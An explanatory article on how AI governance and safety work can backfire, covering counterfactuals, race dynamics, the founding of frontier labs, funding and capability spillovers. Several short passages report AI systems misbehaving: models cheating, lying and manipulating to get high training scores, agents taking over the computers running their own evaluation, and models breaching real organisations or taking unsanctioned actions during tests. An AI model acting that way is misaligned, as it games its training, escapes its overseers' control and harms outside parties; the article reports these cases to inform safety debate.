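# How AI governance work can backfire, and how practitioners try to prevent it

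## What does it mean for AI governance work to backfire?

AI governance work concerns how governments and companies regulate, oversee and steer artificial intelligence. It backfires when it leaves the world worse, on the measure the worker cares about, than the world would have been without it. Many people who do this work fear what the most capable general AI systems could do, or what people could do with them. The few companies that build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies. Some people in governance also fear that their own efforts could add to the danger. For example, a warning might excite the wrong audience, or a weak law might take the place of a good one.

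### The work and its aims

In a career review from around 2023, 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, sorted AI governance into six kinds of work. Government staff draft and enforce rules. Researchers in think tanks and universities work out what the rules should require. Policy teams inside AI companies write internal safeguards and deal with regulators, while advocates and lobbyists press lawmakers and companies from outside. Auditors and evaluators test AI systems. In early 2023, for example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before the companies released them. The sixth kind is international work, especially between the United States and China. The charity knew of few openings for advocates at the time, but by late 2026 it listed AI safety advocacy as a separate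 career path.

People in AI governance have various aims, including stopping companies from releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, keeping AI from making nuclear and biological weapons more dangerous, and preventing an arms race in which countries or companies drop precautions to get ahead. Some want to slow development if it outpaces anyone's ability to control the results. The worst case 80,000 Hours considers is human extinction, which helps explain why it takes the possibility of making things worse so seriously.

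### Compared with what?

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* illustrates accidental harm with a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, says they know first aid and starts treating the patient. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student's first aid is better than no treatment, but without the student, an experienced doctor would have seen the patient.

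An action's counterfactual is what would have happened without it. If W₁ is how well things go when someone acts, and W₀ is how well they would have gone otherwise, the effect of the action is W₁ − W₀, and the action has backfired when that difference is below zero. Nobody observes W₀, and it is not obvious how many indirect effects to include in it. As the charity points out, the ambulance that didn't go to the pedestrian was free to go to someone in a worse state.

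The same thing can happen with a law. Suppose an advocate persuades a legislature to pass a weak requirement for AI testing. This is better than no law. But if a stronger bill would have passed the next year, and lawmakers now consider the matter settled, the advocate has made things worse than they would have been, as the medical student did. If another group would have gotten the same weak bill passed anyway, the advocate has had almost no effect.

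A before-and-after comparison can't show whether a policy backfired either. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. They dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl then drove the epidemic, and deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws did not stop the crisis, but that doesn't mean they backfired, since deaths might have risen faster without them.

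A bad outcome is also different from a bad decision. 80,000 Hours deliberately excludes from its account cases where someone made the best available choice and had bad luck. A researcher might consult widely and publish a warning that nearly all her colleagues think useful, only for a reader nobody could have foreseen to misuse it. Her work would have backfired, but her decision may still have been sound. A reckless campaign can also produce a good law by luck. Anyone who judges by results alone will draw the wrong lesson from both examples, and that risk is high in a field with few completed cases, where luck may explain much of what happened.

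### Why this field may be unusually exposed

80,000 Hours uses the term "fragile fields" for those where one person's mistake can set back everybody else working on the problem. By contrast, a novelist who fails to find a publisher has at worst wasted some time. 80,000 Hours expects accidental harm to cluster in fields that are new and have no settled reputation or direction, and in fields where feedback is so poor that people can't tell whether they are succeeding. Other warning signs are a lack of expert consensus, which leads outsiders to judge a problem by the people who work on it; an opposing group that can use any mistake to discredit the whole field; and information that does damage when it spreads. The charity also considers it a warning sign when things are already going unexpectedly well, because a random shock is then more likely to hurt than to help.

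Global health is relatively safe by these standards because it is large and well established, and people who work in it can often measure success. The charity writes that AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest that we recommend", because people dispute its legitimacy, it has no settled reputation, success is hard to measure, and a main goal is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict.

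The last of these goes deeper than ordinary lobbying. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, compared AI with global health in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025. Almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, he said, whatever someone is trying to achieve, some coalition is usually trying to achieve the exact opposite. He and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed how many organisations should control advanced AI. Limiting it to a few closely supervised projects would make AI systems easier to keep in check, but would also make it easier for the people in charge to seize power. Wide access would make both harder. Karnofsky thinks that nearly anything involving policy reduces one of these dangers and increases the other, and so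 has close to a 50% chance of doing harm.

He also argued that a company unsure what to do can sensibly keep its options open, but that giving a government a new power "just in case" is different, because later officeholders may use it for ends its designers would have hated.

Some AI governance jobs are more likely to backfire than others. In 2026 80,000 Hours warned that AI policy roles in the US government have a "higher risk of inadvertently doing harm than most other governance paths". Even minor federal policies can have large effects, and most colleagues in government have priorities other than AI safety. Government also resists change, which makes a harmful policy much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. An official may never learn whether a policy she helped to enact did any good. The charity's newer review of national security jobs, summarised in 80,000 Hours'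 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), also lists the risk of lending legitimacy to reckless uses of AI.

The charity's warnings are more credible because it recruits people into these careers and so has some reason to play the risks down. They are still judgements, though. The charity offers no tally of good and bad outcomes across fields, and one would be very hard to produce because W₀ can never be observed. One trait on its list also no longer applies as strongly. In a poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 65% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so outsiders no longer treat the whole subject as eccentric. But popularity carries a risk too, because a subject that wins elections can easily become identified with one party. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Wiblin ranked AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest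 reason for the Democrats' gains.

### How one percentage point can change the answer

Simple arithmetic shows why people in the field worry so much about unlikely disasters. Suppose a project has three possible results: a modest gain, worth +1; no effect, worth 0; and a serious setback, worth −10. To get the project's expected value, multiply the value of each result by its probability and add up the products. The figures below are illustrative.

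| | Chance of +1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 55% | 40% | 5% | +0.05 |
| One point more risk | 55% | 39% | 6% | −0.05 |
| Three points less risk | 55% | 43% | 2% | +0.35 |

In the first row, the project is eleven times as likely to help as to harm, but it is barely worth doing. If one percentage point moves from "no effect" to "serious setback", the project is no longer worth doing, even though it is still about nine times as likely to help as to harm. Nobody can tell a 5% chance of a setback from a 6% chance in a field like this one. When people say the sign of their impact is uncertain, they mean that they cannot tell whether the total is above or below zero.

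In the third row, cutting the chance of a setback by three percentage points adds 0.30 to the total. Moving three points from "no effect" to success would add only 0.03. This is why careful practitioners put effort into precautions, such as asking colleagues before acting alone.

All of this depends on the worst result being −10. If it were −2, the first estimate would be +0.45, and one point either way would hardly matter. So the example supports caution only where a mistake can do many times more damage than a success does good. 80,000 Hours believes that the downside in fragile fields can match or exceed the upside, which is a weaker claim than the ten-to-one ratio assumed in the example.

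Karnofsky is more pessimistic than the charity. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether a well-defined AI project could be 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Wiblin leaned towards 60/40 for some technical work over the next few decades, but added that most such work will probably make no difference. Karnofsky answered: "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He meant that the true odds are barely better than even, and that people will always overrate how reliably good their actions are. He still called AI safety a great cause, and said he has to live with the possibility that his own impact will turn out negative.

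Karnofsky's main example was alignment research, the technical effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A promising technique could draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or persuade a company that it has solved the problem when it hasn't. Wiblin added that a small group might use better control over AI to take power, and Karnofsky agreed. Karnofsky has also heard many stories of people who did excellent safety work but caused damage by badly annoying someone important.

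Karnofsky's estimate covers only the chance that an action does any net good, while the table also includes how much good or harm each result brings. A project with even odds can be well worth doing if its successes would do more good than its failures would do harm. He was also judging actions by their effects over billions of years. For a less ambitious goal, he thought 60/40 was more reasonable, and he said that malaria nets would also come out close to 50/50 if one counted their effects on all future generations. Much of his pessimism therefore comes from the time horizon and would apply to almost any cause.

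Wiblin objected that if the whole field doubled in size, the odds of a better outcome would surely be higher than 51%. Karnofsky agreed, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that each of 10,000 people independently has a 51% chance of adding one unit of good and a 49% chance of subtracting one. The total comes out positive about 98% of the time, even though each person's contribution is almost a coin toss. This result depends on people's errors being independent. If everyone in a field reads the same essays and makes the same mistake, their errors add up instead of cancelling out, and a larger field does more harm.

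### Published lists of downside risks

The 2023 review by 80,000 Hours lists several ways AI governance work could do harm, including pushing one policy at the expense of a better one, talking about AI in ways that raise tension between countries, and setting precedents that dangerous people could later exploit. It also mentions funding projects that turn out to be dangerous, and giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. The organization's later guide to US government work adds the danger of tying AI safety to one ideological camp.

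*Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, a set of quick notes for fellows of a Cambridge programme on existential risk, covers much of the same ground. (Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now.) The notes also warn against bad first impressions, against catchy but misleading descriptions of a problem, which are hard to dislodge, and against attracting reckless people to a subject that few had noticed. They quote an overlapping list by Asya Bergal, who pointed out that a project can crowd out others, with policymakers expecting everyone who has similar concerns to go through it.

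These lists record what informed people fear, but they don't show how often the harms occur. Their agreement also counts for less than it seems to, because their writers belong to one small, closely linked community. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* discloses that the charity's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the renamed organisation that Karnofsky cofounded.

Critics outside that community worry that AI safety advocates are helping to weaken safety rules that already worked. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that speculative talk of existential risk, together with an unproven story about an arms race, has helped to justify a faster rollout of military AI. The report's standard of comparison is the strict risk limits that engineers developed for nuclear systems during the Cold War.

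### Is faster AI progress a harm at all?

The Cambridge notes warn against advancing risky areas of research, while 80,000 Hours warns against suppressing technology that would do society enormous good. These concerns can conflict, so whether a piece of governance work has backfired can depend on which outcome a person fears more.

The strongest case for going slower starts from the state of safety techniques. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training AI models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, and he expects progress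 to speed up in 2027 and 2028 as AI takes over more of AI research. He pointed to the 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computers running their own evaluation. He concluded that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. The incident is strong evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence that extra time would solve the problem.

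One argument for developing AI quickly is that, if advanced AI will cure diseases and raise living standards, each year of delay leaves some people sick or poor who would otherwise not have been. Society builds most technologies first and deals with problems as they appear. Karnofsky and Wiblin both favour that approach for nearly every technology, but they make an exception for AI because they think it could produce a second species as capable as humans. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology with fixable faults has no reason to make that exception.

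There is also the matter of who slows down. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal. But if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, that less careful people would take over the work, and that the result would be worse on balance. (He has a large financial stake in one of those companies, since his wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president.)

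A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a year's delay forfeits one year of AI's benefits and lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe by *d*. If the catastrophe would destroy *N* years of those benefits, delay is worthwhile when *d* × *N* is greater than 1. For someone who cares about people alive today, *N* might be 50, so a year's delay would have to lower the risk by more than two percentage points. For someone who counts all future generations, *N* might be a million, and a reduction of just over a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would be enough. People who expect careless developers to gain from a slowdown may think *d* is negative, in which case no value of *N* makes delay worthwhile.

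A person who welcomes faster AI development will not regard a warning that sped it up as a backfire. But a law that fails to do what its supporters wanted and prevents a better one from passing is a backfire whether or not one welcomes faster development.

The main routes by which governance work might do harm are these:

- Warnings about AI, and tests of it, help people to build more powerful systems or encourage them to try.
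- Talk of a race with China makes both countries hurry.
- Cooperation with AI companies makes unsafe development look acceptable.
- New rules burden small firms more than large ones and entrench the biggest companies.
- Lawmakers act too early or aim at the wrong thing, and then cannot easily undo it.
- Campaigns for AI safety provoke a backlash against it.
- Attention to one risk leaves too little for a larger one.

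## Have warnings about AI, and tests of it, sped it up?

Anyone who warns that AI could become powerful enough to end civilisation also tells people that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and some of them will want to build it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard. The information can be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to such details or ideas, even when they are already public.

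Bostrom's explanation is that someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If a country's experts constantly discuss defending against viruses, they show the attacker where to look, and the better they are at finding the country's worst weakness, the more they help. Clumsy secrecy also attracts attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom thought it possible that studying existential risk does more harm than good, though he liked to believe otherwise, and he did not try to estimate how common or serious such hazards are.

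Unlike Bostrom's adversary, who wants to cause harm, the founders of the leading AI companies mostly said they wanted to prevent it. A warning that AI will be powerful and dangerous can still lead a reader to start an AI company, if he believes he would handle the technology better than whoever else might build it. The warning has backfired only if his company advanced AI faster than others would have, and if the lost time mattered more than whatever else the warning achieved, such as getting people to work on safety.

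### DeepMind

In 2010 almost nobody wanted to fund a company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything a human brain can do. Help from people who worried about AI could therefore have made a real difference to DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three of DeepMind's founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky introduced one of them, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested about $2.25 million. The founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks.

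Elon Musk's investment is even closer to a pure attention hazard. Around 2012 he told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. According to an online *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Musk then bragged about the investment to Google cofounder Larry Page, and this may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014.

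By then, though, large companies were already trying to hire AI researchers for ordinary business reasons. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published an image-recognition system whose accuracy surprised the field. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction and stopped it at $44 million, while the bids were still climbing, because he wanted to work for Google. By the end of that year both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind, and Thiel had decided against investing more in it, partly because he now found it too mainstream. Google eventually bought DeepMind for $650 million.

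So Yudkowsky's introduction could have been decisive for only about two years. Without it, Hassabis might have found another backer (he had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel), or he and his colleagues might have taken jobs at a large company in 2013. In the second case, DeepMind would not have existed, which may have mattered. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected.

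### OpenAI

OpenAI shows the clearest link between fear of AI and the founding of a company. Musk and Page argued at Musk's birthday party in July 2015 about whether machines would destroy humanity, and Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk later testified that this argument helped motivate the creation of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, shared the aim. To Vima's *The Inside Story of How Altman and Musk Went From Friends to Bitter Enemies*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal account, reports that the founders wanted to keep Google from deciding what AI would mean for the human race.

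The emails between OpenAI's founders show both caution and haste. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws under which OpenAI's board would have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Three months later Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months so that top researchers would take notice. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote that a company building safe AGI needed to have the best AI results each year. OpenAI (2024) chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so they may not be a fair sample.

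Musk had motives besides fear. He had tried to buy DeepMind and lost to Google, and Metz and colleagues describe him as angry about it. But it is hard to imagine him backing a nonprofit lab to counter Google if he had thought superintelligent machines were harmless.

Without OpenAI, progress on language models would probably have been slower for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind disparaged OpenAI's approach as brute force, and around 2019 they underestimated how much better models would get as they grew. Companies were also fairly cautious about releasing new models before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to the review's summary of Mallaby's book, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, and Google then hurried out its own chatbot. If that is right, the rush to release chatbots began with OpenAI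 and Anthropic, two companies whose founders had set out to be careful. Google had the money and researchers to build a chatbot anyway, so the delay without OpenAI might have been a few months or a few years.

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). The Spectator's *The end is nigh* cites the remark about OpenAI as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence.

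Altman was giving his opinion of a critic who had recently been attacking him in public. Reporting by Metz and colleagues supports the part about DeepMind. Altman offered no evidence for the rest, and he could not know what he and Musk would have done if Yudkowsky had never written anything. Yudkowsky regards the launch of OpenAI as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

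In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the main reason for the grant was the partnership that came with it. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

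The published reasons for the grant do not cover whether it might speed up AI. A participant in the forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* called faster AI development perhaps the most important potential harm.

OpenAI was already fifteen months old when it received the grant, so the grant did not create it. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would not have started up. He thinks that without the grant it would most likely have sought investors and set up its for-profit arm somewhat earlier than 2019. If he is right, the grant may even have slowed AI development by delaying commercial pressure.

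Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was worth more to OpenAI than the $1 billion in pledges announced by its backers would suggest. The grant was equal to 3% of those pledges, but Musk, who had promised the largest share, ended up giving only about $38 million, according to R&D World. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips on which researchers train AI, from 600 to 5,000, which he estimated would cost no more than about $18 million over the next year. Open Philanthropy's annual payment would have covered more than half of that. OpenAI would have noticed losing the grant, although it might have replaced the money quickly.

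One critic of the grant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a model impressive enough to attract a flood of investment. After *n* draws, the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a lab with no other funds, $30 million raises that chance from zero to 26%. For a lab that already has $300 million, it adds only about 1.3 percentage points. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen it raise several rounds of funding on a good story and modest milestones. A lab that can raise money that way does not need a winning ball before its funds run out.

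Some critics focused on the endorsement that came with the grant rather than the money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Such backing could influence where people choose to work. A commenter in the forum thread guessed that people concerned about AI safety had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, though he did not think most of them were there because of the grant. He still considered it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence it gave them.

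The disagreement is about how much acceleration a gain in safety is worth. The thread's participants considered a grant that made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though nobody had a way to measure either number. One thought this was an amazingly good trade. Another leaned towards thinking that a speed-up of 0.1% would outweigh the same gain in focus, but admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

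Outsiders also can't easily tell what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that a director's influence is hard to establish. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and a participant in the thread took this as proof that the grant had worked. Another replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the amount companies used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. That November the board tried to remove Altman but backed down within five days under pressure from investors and employees, so a seat on it carried less power than Open Philanthropy had reason to hope in 2017.

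Karnofsky would prefer slower progress, but he has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doesn't accept that OpenAI has been a negative force. He thinks it takes the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. The grant money probably made little difference to the pace of AI. The case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky said in board meetings, very little of which is public.

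### Anthropic

Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021, about 15 people started Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. Its early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who also funds AI safety work. In 2023, Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

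Tallinn defends his investment by saying that such prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would have funded them if he hadn't. Amazon and Google later invested billions, which suggests he is right. He also says that he spends the proceeds on AI safety, but concedes that the names of safety-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting.

It is harder to say what the founders would have done. They had already built GPT-3 at OpenAI, and would presumably have built larger models if they had stayed. Their departure split a strong team, which may have slowed OpenAI, but it also gave OpenAI a competitor to worry about. If Mallaby is right about the false rumour, that worry hurried the release of ChatGPT.

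Bostrom had described a similar trap in military research. If a leading country cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation, inventing faster doesn't lengthen its lead and brings everyone sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. He advised such a country to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. A careful AI company faces the same problem if its rivals can copy what it does. Defenders of such a company, including Karnofsky, reply that less careful people would otherwise take its place.

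### Safety research that also makes AI better

Safety researchers can speed up AI without persuading anyone if their methods also make AI systems more useful. This is called a capability spillover. The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train AI systems using human judgments. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict such choices, and the system then practises until that model gives it high scores. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. They wanted AI to do what people intend when nobody can write the goal as a formula.

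RLHF also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year the company used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Critics say that safety researchers supplied the step that turned an awkward text predictor into a product, which then attracted money and competitors.

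Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, so companies would have had usable chatbots fairly soon without RLHF. He also thought that holding the method back would have hidden how capable the models already were and led to a more sudden jump later. RLHF mostly makes a model's existing abilities easier to use, which supports his argument if the concern is faster growth in abilities. The argument is weaker if the concern is investment, because investors responded to a chatbot that anyone could talk to.

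Measuring AI can cause spillovers as well. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult math problems for testing AI models. In December, as OpenAI announced a record score on it, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the institute should have been more open and said its contract had limited what it could disclose. According to Epoch, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some material to check the results independently.

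That agreement addresses cheating more than speed. A developer with hundreds of hard problems and reliable answers can still see which changes to its training are working, even if it never trains the model on them. But OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, so Epoch may have saved it only some time and trouble. The problems also gave the public a better idea of what the models could do.

Besiroglu left Epoch and in April 2025 announced Mechanize, a company he had founded with two former colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and tests that AI developers can use to train models to do people's jobs. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy, which the founders expect to bring enormous wealth. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that technology follows economic incentives and that nobody can hold it back for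 long.

The three people who left Epoch meant to speed AI up, so from their point of view nothing has backfired. It looks different to a donor who funded Epoch's research to help society prepare, because the three took their expertise to a company that wants AI to arrive sooner. It is unclear, though, how much difference they made when the large AI companies were already spending heavily.

### When a safety test does the damage

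Tests can also do harm directly. To find out whether a model could help criminals break into computers, testers have to let it attempt break-ins, usually against practice targets. If they set up the test incorrectly, the model may reach real computers.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its own test runs.

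The victims would have been better off without those particular tests, but not necessarily without any testing. A model capable of breaking into three organisations by accident could do much more damage if customers used it knowing nothing about its abilities. The incidents are a strong reason to isolate tests properly, but only a weak reason to stop testing if the testers can manage that isolation.

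### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual reply to most of these charges is that there was so much money in AI that somebody would have pursued it anyway. Hinton's auction supports this, since none of the big bidders needed a philosopher's warning to see that AI was valuable. An email from July 2017 also supports it. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated in the email that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000. He also believed that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the experiments, which suggests that Google would have found them too.

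A participant in the online discussion *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will eventually produce it. On this view, people can only choose between getting it with a warning and getting it without one, and a warning is worth having even if it speeds up development. But even if AGI is inevitable, whether it comes in 2030 or 2040 matters to someone who wants more time for safety research.

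Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race between AI companies was inevitable. The reviewer isn't convinced, because so much of the book's story depends on what Musk and Altman chose to do. Google's behaviour gives the reviewer some support. Google had been developing its own chatbots before ChatGPT but had kept them from the public, although it had strong commercial reasons to want a successful one. It hurried only after a competitor released one.

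Emails, testimony and interviews are good evidence of who introduced whom and what they said they feared, but not of how AI would have developed without those people. Fear of AI probably brought some events forward, especially the release of ChatGPT, and large companies would probably have built similar systems eventually. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the difference was months or years. People who welcome faster AI would count any speedup as a gain.

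## Does talk of a race with China make a race more likely?

An advocate who wants the US government to take AI seriously can get officials' attention faster by mentioning China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that people can get almost anything through by linking it to China. But even if the advocate only wants money for safety testing, officials may conclude that the United States has to build powerful AI before China does.

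Four things have to happen for talk of a race to produce one. Advocates describe AI as a contest with a rival because that wins attention. Officials decide that speed matters most. Safety rules then start to look like handicaps, since the rival might not adopt them. Finally, the rival's officials see the first country hurrying and hurry too. Researchers call the result race dynamics, in which rivals cut safety measures because each fears that another will get ahead.

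Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety even if nobody was seriously racing. A government that wrongly believes it has a competitor will still drop rules it thinks are slowing it down.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up when competing to build powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

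Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose total safety, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. It would then have almost a 70% chance of success, for an expected value of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.6, where the second team no longer gains by challenging it. To win, the second team would now have to cut its safety to 0.3, for an expected value of 0.3, and losing is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5). The leader therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

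The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead stays at 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. This happens because the teams mind losing more, even though neither team's technology has changed.

Race talk could affect both numbers in that fraction. Describing the rival as a tyranny bent on world domination raises enmity. Saying the rival is right behind shrinks the lead officials think they have. With enmity at 0.5, a leading country that believed its lead was 0.1 when it was really 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80% instead of 40%.

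Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum they call µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
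| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close must take risks to stay ahead. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first against more rivals. With µ, the importance of skill, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

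The result about information is awkward for governance researchers who publish comparisons of American and Chinese AI. In the first row of the table, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42% if each side already knows its own strength, but raises it from 0% to 42% if neither side does.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that every team feels the same enmity, and that coming second brings no prize. It also leaves out governments. Readers in an online discussion, *AI arms race*, suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a product that works. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams could build trust, merge or agree to take more care than they would in equilibrium, but they didn't model how.

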